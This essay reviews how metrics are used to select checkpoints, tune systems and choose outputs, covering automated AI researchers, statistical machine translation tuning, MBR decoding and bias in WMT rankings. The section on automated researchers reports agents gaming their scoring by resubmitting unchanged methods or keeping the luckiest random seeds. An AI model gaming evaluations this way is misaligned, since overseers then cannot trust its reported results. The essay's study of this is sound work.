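A stopping rule can work with a badly calibrated metric as long as the scores are in the right order. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tested language-model judges on advice for rice growers that a model had revised over several rounds. The judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than human experts did, yet their average score always peaked within one round of the experts' peak. The best individual judge peaked within one round of the experts in 87.5% of cases. The worst, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5%.

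### Choosing a model for further training

The checkpoint that scores best on an accurate measure may be the wrong one to keep if more training follows. Developers of reasoning models often fine-tune first and then apply reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to see whether the best model after fine-tuning was also the best after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Training on the same examples for eight passes instead of two raised scores after fine-tuning but visibly lowered them after reinforcement learning.

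Validation loss rose in overtrained models whose test scores were still improving, and the models with high loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Loss can therefore be a good guide to which model will learn most from the next stage, even when it is a poor guide to which finished model answers best. This may not hold for every later stage. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model and found perplexity misleading for predicting which would be better after fine-tuning.

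### Automated researchers choosing among methods

AI agents can now invent training methods, test them and keep the one with the best score, which is the same kind of selection with many more candidates. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in documents. For each problem, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes, and each team could work for up to 48 hours.

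A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The combined score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 70% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gets about 12%, whereas an ordinary average would give 36%. If a method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its combined score is zero. This makes it hard to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

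The gains largely held on measures that the agents had not optimised. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests. The chosen methods also improved behaviour on almost every problem in Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The Petri results are the cleanest evidence because nobody used them for selection. The winning scores are less reliable because each is the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues call them "biased upwards".

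Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team optimised a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method covered 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others for the same problem. Three other teams each optimised a different benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. All three raised their scores on the benchmark they optimised, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks they had not used.

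Even with several benchmarks, a method from the middle of the ranking gave most of the benefit. On deception, where Petri scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each problem, so they treat the pattern as an open question.

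One measure, the ability to follow detailed formatting and content instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems. The agents' methods had to pass a check for lost abilities, but because the check used only 200 test prompts, it rejected a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. With a check this loose, selection can favor methods that raise the score at the expense of an ability the score does not reward.

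Some agents also exploited random error on purpose. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw a more elaborate version in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance events in training), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

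Wen and colleagues' agents found a method that closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The best method that two of the researchers had tuned over a week closed 23%. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they adapted it badly, but they also observe that such methods tend to depend on features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

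Repeated selection does not always produce false progress. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that compete in machine learning contests. When the agents scored their own work on data splits they chose themselves, their average standing was the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. When every candidate was scored on the same hidden test set, the average rose from the 71.8th to the 76.0th over the same period. Choosing the final entry on fresh data made little difference beyond that, so the earlier stagnation probably came from inconsistent scoring rather than from agents memorising the test.

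Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reach a similar conclusion from eight machine learning tasks. Agents repeatedly improved models against one validation set, and then a fresh agent received a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). The fresh agent largely reproduced the result without seeing the validation set, so the strategy could not have relied much on that set's quirks. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

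In these tasks the validation score and the final test measured the same quantity on different examples. The findings are therefore reassuring about luck and reuse, but they don't cover metrics that measure the wrong thing. Automated researchers face that problem too. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact reports from three case studies that the scores its agents tried to raise often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

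## The same translation system tuned to different metrics

Tuning uses the metric to set parameters inside the system, whereas choosing among checkpoints leaves each one unchanged. Some of the clearest experiments on tuning used statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks took over. A statistical system assembles a translation from short phrases, and only a few of its parameters are tuned, so a team can change the metric and keep everything else the same.

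### Minimum error rate training

A statistical system gives each candidate translation a weighted score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_M h_M

Each h is a feature of the candidate, such as its length or its log probability under a language model. Each w is the weight on the corresponding feature. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

The most widely used way to set the weights was minimum error rate training (MERT), which Och introduced in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe how it works:

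1. The program translates about a thousand sentences that have reference translations. For each sentence it keeps a list of the highest-scoring candidates under the current weights.
2. It adds these candidates to the lists from earlier rounds.
3. It searches for new weights. For each set of weights it tries, it takes the candidate that would come top of each list and computes the metric on all of them together. It keeps the weights that give the best result.
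4. It translates the sentences again with the new weights, and repeats the process until the lists or the weights stop changing.

Step 3 is difficult because the metric does not change smoothly with the weights. A small change in a weight usually has no effect, until a different candidate suddenly comes top. MERT gets round this by varying one weight at a time. If γ is the amount added to that weight, each candidate's score is a straight line in γ. Neubig and Watanabe give an example with four candidates for one sentence:

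| Candidate | Score | Comes top when γ is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 − 0.8γ | below 1.67 |
| B | 2 − 0.5γ | 1.67 to 3.33 |
| C | 1 − 0.2γ | 3.33 to 3.75 |
| D | −0.5 + 0.2γ | above 3.75 |

The program therefore has to check only four ranges of γ. With many sentences, it collects the crossing points from all of them and computes the metric once for each range between those points. The search can still settle on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

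The metric is used only in step 3, so changing the target means replacing one function. The search will favor weights that raise the score by exploiting a flaw in that function. For example, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) point out in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* that tuning to BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably produce extremely short translations.

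### BLEU against metrics that agree better with people

By 2010 several newer metrics matched human judgements better than BLEU did. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and moving a block of words counts as a single edit. TERp also accepts synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR pairs up words in the translation and the reference, including synonyms and words with the same stem. Cer and colleagues tested whether tuning to such metrics would produce better translations. They used a Chinese–English system with 14 weights and an Arabic–English system with 16 weights, and tuned each to many versions of these metrics. They also tuned to BLEU and its close variant NIST, which gives more credit for matching informative word sequences.

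Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared translations of 200 sentences per language. They saw a reference and two translations, and picked the one that was easier to read and better conveyed the reference. Three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority decided. These are the main results, where "ranking METEOR" is a version whose settings were fitted to human rankings of translations:

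| Source language | Preferred tuning metric | Other metric | Share preferring the first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Ranking METEOR | TERp | 60.0% | 0.003 |
| Chinese | BLEU | TERp | 57.5% | 0.02 |
| Chinese | NIST | TERp | 55.0% | 0.09 |
| Chinese | BLEU | Ranking METEOR | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Chinese | METEOR | BLEU | 52.5% | 0.26 |
| Arabic | BLEU | Ranking METEOR | 62.0% | < 0.001 |
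| Arabic | NIST | TERp | 56.0% | 0.05 |
| Arabic | BLEU | METEOR | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | TERp | BLEU | 51.0% | 0.42 |

Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and NIST were still the best general choice for tuning. The human evaluations support this only weakly, since only three of the 25 reported comparisons have p-values below 0.05. The p-values match a one-sided test in whichever direction the votes fell, so about two of the 25 would be this low by chance. Only the Arabic preference for BLEU over ranking METEOR remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. A safer conclusion is that the newer metrics agree more closely with people, but tuning to them brought no visible benefit over tuning to BLEU.

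Tuning to TERp also gave less consistent results than tuning to BLEU. When the researchers tuned the Chinese system five times from different random starting points, the BLEU scores of the TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the BLEU-tuned ones. The workers seem to have judged only one system per metric, so TERp may have lost partly because of an unlucky run, though a developer who tunes only once takes the same risk.

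TER agrees with people better than WER, an older metric that counts edits without allowing block moves. Yet people preferred WER tuning to TERp tuning 51.5% of the time in both languages, which is effectively a tie. The researchers also suggest that TER's more sophisticated treatment of word order did not help because the systems probably lacked the features to take advantage of block moves, so adjusting their weights could do little. A metric can be better at distinguishing finished translations because of a trait that the system being tuned cannot change.

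Scores on other metrics exaggerated the differences between the systems. The Chinese system tuned to standard METEOR had a much worse TER than the BLEU-tuned system, at 84.7 edits per 100 reference words compared with 76.8. People still slightly preferred the METEOR-tuned translations, but the preference was not statistically significant.

### Tuning to TESLA

A year later, *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) reported the opposite result with a different family of metrics. Liu and colleagues tuned Joshua, an open-source statistical system, to BLEU, TER, TESLA-M and TESLA-F.

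TESLA-M matches word sequences, as BLEU does, but differs in three ways. It gives partial credit for synonyms and related forms. It divides a sequence's weight by ten for each function word (such as "the" or "of") in the sequence. It weights recall, the share of the reference that the translation covers, more heavily than precision, the share of the translation that matches the reference. TESLA-F adds paraphrases of whole phrases and a language model score, and learns how to combine the parts from human judgements.

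Twelve judges, four for each language pair, ranked the four systems' translations of 200 sentences and could declare ties. Kappa measures their agreement beyond chance.

| Language pair | Preferred TESLA-M tuning | Preferred BLEU tuning | No preference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 52.1% | 29.1% | 18.8% | 0.53 |
| Spanish–English | 50.6% | 31.0% | 18.4% | 0.42 |
| German–English | 36.9% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 0.10 |

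All three preferences for TESLA-M are statistically significant at the 1% level. The French and Spanish results are convincing because they would remain significant even if the four verdicts on each sentence counted as one, but the German result would not. The German judges agreed on 39.7% of comparisons, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Such disagreement mostly obscures a real preference and is unlikely to create a false one, but it leaves the size of the German advantage very uncertain.

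A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better systems. For German, the TESLA-M-tuned system scored 45.6 on BLEU, while the BLEU-tuned system scored 49.6. Such a large difference was also hard to predict from the metrics' correlations with human rankings. At WMT 2010, the system-level correlation for translation into English was 0.93 for TESLA-M and 0.89 for BLEU.

Length accounted for much of the difference. Translations from the TESLA-tuned systems averaged about 26.5 words, compared with 22.4 for BLEU tuning, 21.7 for TER tuning and 22 for the human references. BLEU and TER tuning often led the system to drop small words. For example, one French sentence was translated as "but the expense of a debt of the state" with BLEU tuning and "but at the expense of a greater debt of the state" with TESLA-M tuning.

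The judges might have preferred longer translations. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and did not find that the TESLA-tuned ones tended to be too long, but they did not test a BLEU-tuned system that produced longer text. They suggest that a stronger brevity penalty, more weight on recall or less weight on function words might give BLEU much of TESLA-M's advantage.

A tuned system's behaviour is also hard to predict from the metric's formula. TESLA-M gives little credit for function words, yet the systems tuned to it translated them surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues think this may be because tuning could set the weights to leave those words to the language model. BLEU and TER work on very different principles, but the systems tuned to them gave identical translations for 69% of the French test sentences. The systems tuned to BLEU and TESLA-M differed on 90%, even though those two formulas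 are more alike.

### Changing only the references

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, kept the BLEU formula but changed the human translations it compares output with. Professional translators tend to follow the wording and sentence order of the source, so BLEU with ordinary references rewards systems that do the same. Freitag and colleagues instead used references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Earlier work had found that BLEU scores based on such references agree better with human judgements.

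They developed two neural English-to-German translation systems, making every design decision by standard BLEU for one and by paraphrased BLEU for the other. Ten linguists rated the quality of both systems' translations of 1,000 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Ten others, who did not see the English, chose the more fluent translation or called a tie.

| Measure | Developed on standard BLEU | Developed on paraphrased BLEU |
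|---|---|---|
| Standard BLEU | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Paraphrased BLEU | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The system that people clearly preferred scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU. Its translations were less literal. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the system developed on standard BLEU wrote "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", which is word for word and makes little sense in German. The preferred system wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" ("Tomorrow everything is different"). The word sequences that contributed most to the gap in standard BLEU were stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("He said that"), which tend to be common in literal translations that keep the English sentence structure.

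Some of the 5.2-point gap was specific to the translations used as references. The gap was 2.3 points when measured against a second set of ordinary human translations. Against paraphrases of that set, the system developed on paraphrased BLEU was again slightly ahead, 13.5 to 13.1.

Freitag and colleagues used ensembling, in which several models jointly predict each word, only in the system developed on standard BLEU. Combining four models raised standard BLEU on the test set from 41.2 to 43.1 but lowered paraphrased BLEU from 13.6 to 13.3. (These standard scores include sentences originally written in German, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) Freitag and colleagues suspect that an ensemble favours common, average wording because it promotes phrases that all the models agree on. The decision to leave the ensemble out of the other system was close, since it lowered the paraphrased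 score by only 0.1 points on the development set, which they used to decide.

The two scores disagreed in the other direction on back-translation, which machine-translates German text into English to create extra training examples. On test sentences originally written in English, back-translation lowered standard BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 and raised paraphrased BLEU from 12.6 to 13.1. Both final systems used it because it raised standard BLEU when the test set also included sentences originally written in German.

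In the last step, each system generated 50 candidates per sentence and reranked them with a weighted sum of scores from 21 translation models and two language models. The researchers set these weights with MERT. One language model was trained on original German text and the other on German translated from English, so the weights could make the output more natural or more literal.

The final systems therefore differed in more than their weights. One reranked candidates from an ensemble and the other from a single model, and Freitag and colleagues did not test the ensemble with weights tuned to paraphrased BLEU. The standard development set had 2,998 sentences, half of them originally German, while the paraphrased set had only the 1,500 that were originally English, like the sentences in the human evaluation. A third system, developed on standard references for those 1,500 sentences, would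 have separated the effect of paraphrasing from that of closer-matching data. The human ratings show that these decisions together led to a better system, but not how much each contributed.

### Why better agreement with people does not settle the choice

In Zhou and Xu's selection experiment, the metric that agreed best with people was also the best for choosing among existing models. But tuning creates new outputs, and a metric that correlates with human ratings of the old outputs may not correlate with ratings of the new ones. Researchers have since seen something similar with reward models, where training with the more accurate one can produce the worse model.

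Denkowski and Lavie (2011) note in *Meteor 1.3* that the outputs used to test metrics come mostly from systems tuned to BLEU. Fitting METEOR's settings to human judgements of such outputs gave recall much more weight than precision. This is fairly harmless when all the translations have a sensible length, and tuning to BLEU does little to encourage extra words.

Suppose a reference has 20 words. Translation A has 20 words, of which 14 match, so its precision and recall are both 0.70. Translation B has 30 words, of which 17 match, so its precision is 0.57 and its recall 0.85. METEOR combines the two as

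F = P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R)

where P is precision and R is recall. With α = 0.85, the setting fitted to human rankings, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.79. With the balanced setting, α = 0.5, B scores only 0.68. (The full metric also has penalties for broken-up matches and separate weights for different kinds of words.) MERT can therefore raise the first version's score by adding words.

Denkowski and Lavie tuned an Urdu–English system three times to each metric and averaged the results. On news text, tuning to the version of METEOR fitted to human rankings gave a BLEU score of 19.3 and a TER of 94.6 (lower TER is better). Tuning to BLEU gave 23.7 and 72.5, and tuning to a balanced version of METEOR gave 24.9 and 69.5. By these automatic scores, the version fitted to human rankings was the worst of the three tuning targets.

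TESLA-M weights recall almost as heavily, with α = 0.8, and judges liked the longer translations produced by the system tuned to it. Tuning to a metric that favors recall may help a system that drops words but harm one that doesn't.

WMT's shared *Invitation-only Task* (2011) tested some of these metrics with human judges. The organisers gave each team the same Urdu–English version of Joshua to tune to its own metric. Judges preferred the BLEU-tuned translations to the TESLA-F-tuned ones by 32% to 19%, and the rest were ties. They preferred translations tuned to the balanced version of METEOR over the BLEU-tuned ones by only 11% to 9%, so METEOR's advantage on automatic scores did not carry over to human judgments of this system.

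The TESLA result is the most direct conflict with Liu and colleagues, who also used Joshua and MERT. The languages were different, and the Urdu system had four references per tuning sentence where Liu and colleagues had one. Four references cover more of the acceptable wordings, which may leave less for TESLA's synonym matching to add. The Urdu translations were also poor, and judges may have struggled to tell them apart. That could explain the many ties but not why TESLA-F lost.

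The findings of Cer and colleagues conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than the two teams' conclusions suggest, because Cer's team never tested TESLA. Both teams compared BLEU with a metric from the TER family as a tuning target, and neither found the TER-type metric clearly better. Liu's judges preferred BLEU tuning to TER tuning by 11.4% to 6.5% for French and saw no significant difference for Spanish or German.

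A metric can be useful for tuning without being the best at evaluation. Chen, Kuhn and Larkin (2012) designed PORT specifically for tuning. It penalises translations for being too long as well as too short and takes account of word order. For ranking systems that translate into English, its correlation with human judgments was 0.801, barely above BLEU's 0.792 and below METEOR's 0.834. Yet in 300 comparisons, judges preferred PORT tuning to BLEU tuning by 45.3% to 32.7%. The judges were the researchers' colleagues, and the team excluded the four of the original 14 who disagreed most with the others. The researchers did not ask people to compare PORT tuning with METEOR tuning, so the study doesn't show that PORT was the better tuning target despite its lower correlation.

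PORT tuning even produced higher BLEU scores on new Chinese text than BLEU tuning did, with 27.2 against 26.8 for a small training set and 30.3 against 29.9 for a large one. Similarly, Cer and colleagues found that a Chinese system tuned to BLEU with sequences of up to three words scored 0.7 points higher on ordinary four-word BLEU than a system tuned to four-word BLEU. Tuning finds weights that score well on the development set, and a slightly different metric may lead to weights that work better on other text.

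The search algorithm also matters. Human judges ranked six tuned systems in the Czech–English tuning task at WMT (2016). They placed the system tuned to BLEU with the MIRA algorithm first and the one tuned to BLEU with MERT last, although they found few clear differences between the systems. A metric that looks like a poor target in one experiment may therefore just be hard for that experiment's search algorithm to optimise.

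## Selecting outputs and data by a metric, then grading with it

MERT used a metric to set a system's weights. Developers can also use a metric to select which of a model's translations the user receives, without changing the weights, or to select the examples the model learns from. They often then grade the finished system with the same metric or a similar one. A scoring error that helped a translation get selected will also raise its grade.

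### How MBR decoding works

With ordinary greedy decoding, a model writes the most likely next word at each step. With MBR decoding, it produces many different translations by sampling at random, and a program compares them with each other. No human reference exists when a user asks for a translation, so the samples take its place. Each candidate h gets the score

average(h) = (u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_N)) / N

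where u is the metric and y₁ to y_N are the samples that serve as references. The program returns the candidate with the highest average. It often uses the same samples as candidates and references, so 20 samples need 400 comparisons per sentence and 256 samples need 65,536.

Suppose the metric is simply the share of words that two seven-word sentences have in common, and the model produces three candidates:

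- A: "The committee approved the budget on Friday"
- B: "The committee passed the budget on Friday"
- C: "The committee approved the budget on Monday"

| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.86 | – | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.71 | – | 0.79 |

(Comparing each candidate with itself would add the same amount to all three scores.) MBR picks A, which is closest to the others. If B had been "The committee passed the budget on Monday", MBR would have picked C. MBR finds the most typical translation, which is correct only if the model is usually right.

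### How a metric's errors enter its own score

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the name metric interference for building and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source text, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference, it computes

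M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where M′ is the metric that helped to shape the translation. M′ may be M itself or a metric with similar errors. Interference is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in MBR. It is indirect when the metric changes the model's weights, through the choice of training data or by serving as a reward.

The final evaluation uses a human reference that was not used in the selection, which removes errors specific to one comparison. But a metric can also overrate a trait of a translation no matter what the translation is compared with. Suppose the metric in the example always scores C 0.2 too high. C's average rises to 0.99, and MBR selects it. If the human reference is "On Friday the committee agreed the budget", the metric then gives C 0.91 and A 0.86. The developer sees an improvement, although C has the wrong day and would score only 0.71 without the metric's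 error.

### What happened when COMET chose the translations

Pombal and colleagues tested MBR on Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from the company Unbabel. They sampled 20 candidates for each sentence of the WMT 2023 test set and ran MBR with four metrics in turn. These are the average scores for English–Chinese, where a lower MetricX score is better:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
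|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier calibration in which a lead of more than one point normally means that people would prefer the leading system over 90% of the time. They think that percentage is too high under interference, when the metric used for grading also selected the outputs. For comparison, greedy decoding with Tower-v2-70B, a model ten times as large, scored 87.32, which is 0.10 points above the smaller model.

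The drop of about four points in chrF and BLEU does not measure the change in quality either, since people in Freitag and colleagues' experiment clearly preferred the system with the lower BLEU score. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics may be biased against MBR with learned metrics, but do not establish how much of the gap is real.

English–Chinese was also the most extreme of the four translation directions tested. In the other three, MBR with COMET raised COMET by 0.74 to 1.31 points, lowered chrF by only 0.93 to 1.25, and raised BLEURT slightly.

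COMET and chrF agreed on most individual sentences. When the researchers compared the two sizes of Tower, both with greedy decoding, the metrics agreed on which translation was better for over 70% of the English–Chinese sentences. When they compared MBR with greedy decoding on the smaller model, the metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences, while for about 33% COMET rose and chrF fell. Where MBR left chrF unchanged, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

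### Why switching to a related metric leaves much of the bias

Developers who know about interference often select with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics don't share errors. Learned translation metrics have similar designs and are trained on largely the same human ratings. On the English–Chinese data, the correlation between COMET and BLEURT was 0.75.

Selecting translations with BLEURT can interfere with grading by COMET. When Pombal and colleagues compared individual sentences in one translation direction, they found that MBR with BLEURT made COMET too high relative to chrF, as MBR with COMET did, but to a lesser degree. The average COMET score didn't show this because it fell only slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, while chrF fell by more than four points. In the other three directions, MBR with BLEURT raised the average COMET score.

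A comparison with chrF cannot show which of the two metrics is wrong, so the researchers also used human scores from WMT24. They compared English–Chinese translations by Tower-v2-70B, which had used MBR with COMET, and by GPT-4, which human raters had ranked first, with those of four systems that had certainly not used COMET. For the same advantage in human scores over these four systems, Tower's translations tended to have a larger COMET advantage than GPT-4's. This is better evidence of inflation than the drop in chrF, although it comes from one language pair and Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their decoding.

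### Filtering training data

Filtering usually relies on quality estimation because web-scale collections of translated text have no separate references. Pombal and colleagues started with 10 million pairs of source sentences and translations from OPUS, a public collection. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 of these pairs, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores from one of three metrics. The metrics were CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, and xCOMET and MetricX, both used without references.

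The metrics chose very different data. MetricX and xCOMET had only about 30 examples in common, going by the reported overlap, whereas two random selections of this size would share about 640. These are the scores for English–Chinese:

| Data chosen by | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
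| xCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on data filtered with that metric. Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics are biased toward such models, and that interference makes it hard to tell which filter is best.

The results for the other three directions are less ambiguous. In those, the data chosen by CometKiwi gave the best score on all three filtering metrics, including xCOMET and MetricX. CometKiwi filtering also beat random selection on every metric in all four directions, even on BLEU and chrF, which have little in common with CometKiwi. No people rated these translations, but the improvement is probably real.

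xCOMET filtering for English–German shows how a developer could be misled. The model's xCOMET score rose from 61.2 to 63.0 compared with random selection, while chrF fell from 50.8 to 39.6, BLEU from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5. A developer who filtered and graded with xCOMET alone would have recorded a gain.

Overall, results varied less between metrics for filtering than for MBR. Filtering gives a metric only indirect influence over the output, since the model still generates its own translations of new sentences, whereas MBR uses the metric to choose each translation.

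### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the inflated score instead of replacing the metric. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not been used to choose it:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower with greedy decoding, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
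2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees (1,000 here).
3. Score the MBR system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

The method needs no human ratings, but MBR with COMET also inflates related metrics, so the inputs in step 3 carry some of the same bias. Using only BLEU and chrF as inputs would avoid most of this bias, but that version was much worse at ranking systems.

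The researchers tested MINTADJUST on 11 language pairs from WMT24, using every pair of systems that included Tower with MBR. They measured success by soft pairwise accuracy, which averages 1 − |p_human − p_metric| over the pairs of systems. Each pair has two p-values, one from human scores and one from the metric, so a metric does well if it ranks systems as people do and with similar confidence. The last column covers only the comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

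| Metric | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Across all comparisons, the correction made almost no difference on average. It raised accuracy for English–Japanese from 0.55 to 0.60 but lowered it for English–Ukrainian from 0.81 to 0.72. Among strong systems, it raised accuracy by 0.007, and about 60% of that gain came from Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.27. A metric that always gave p = 0.5 (complete uncertainty) would score at least 0.5, so even the corrected scores were confidently wrong for that pair.

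Some of the 18 versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best reached 0.8656 by learning from all the other systems and using only metrics that need a reference. The researchers compared the versions on the same data they used to measure success, so this figure is probably somewhat too high.

The unadjusted COMET score did at least as well as any of the other single metrics, even though Tower's translations had been selected with COMET. A developer who switched to MetricX or CometKiwi to avoid interference would not have ranked Tower any more accurately.

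### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT24 had the same problem in public. The organisers received too many systems for people to rate, so they first ranked them automatically by combining MetricX with CometKiwi. Unbabel-Tower70B, the MBR system in Pombal and colleagues' tests, came first for all 11 language pairs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it was in the winning group for only eight of them once people had rated the translations. It had the highest human score outright only for English–Czech. These are four of the results, with human scores out of 100:

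| Language pair | Best machine translation system | Its human score | Tower's human score | Tower's place among machine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | Unbabel-Tower70B | 91.6 | 91.6 | 1st of 15 |
| English–Icelandic | Dubformer | 84.3 | 80.2 | 3rd of 10 |
| English–Spanish | Dubformer | 93.4 | 88.9 | 5th of 13 |
| English–Japanese | ONLINE-B | 91.1 | 89.7 | 6th of 12 |

The organisers explained the result by saying they had probably ranked systems with "the same metric (COMET)" that Tower used for MBR. They actually used CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, and MetricX, which comes from a different developer. They had combined two metrics with different underlying models to reduce bias. The result therefore suggests that related metrics can share enough errors to put the wrong system first, as Pombal and colleagues found.

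For WMT25, the organisers widened the mix to five scores, weighted equally for most language pairs. Three came from learned metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). The organisers warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the results might still favour systems that rerank their outputs with a metric. They had included the judges partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used the same judging method as a reward in training.

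Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) uses this discrepancy as its example of biased automatic scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the raters, winning 14 language pairs.

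The preliminary scores already showed signs of this. For English–Czech, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini (0.639 to 0.574 on xCOMET, for example), while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. The difference was 91.5 to 89.4 for GPT-4.1 and a negligible 83.8 to 83.7 for Command A. Because three of the five metrics were learned metrics, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked higher on average. Averaging also gave two other English–Czech systems, Laniqo and Claude 4, almost the same rank, although the judges scored Claude 4 more than 11 points higher.

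For English–Bhojpuri, the organisers ranked systems by chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, because nobody had established that the usual metrics work for Bhojpuri. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35. This is only suggestive evidence that tuning on learned metrics had raised its ranks for other language pairs, because the system may be weak at Bhojpuri.

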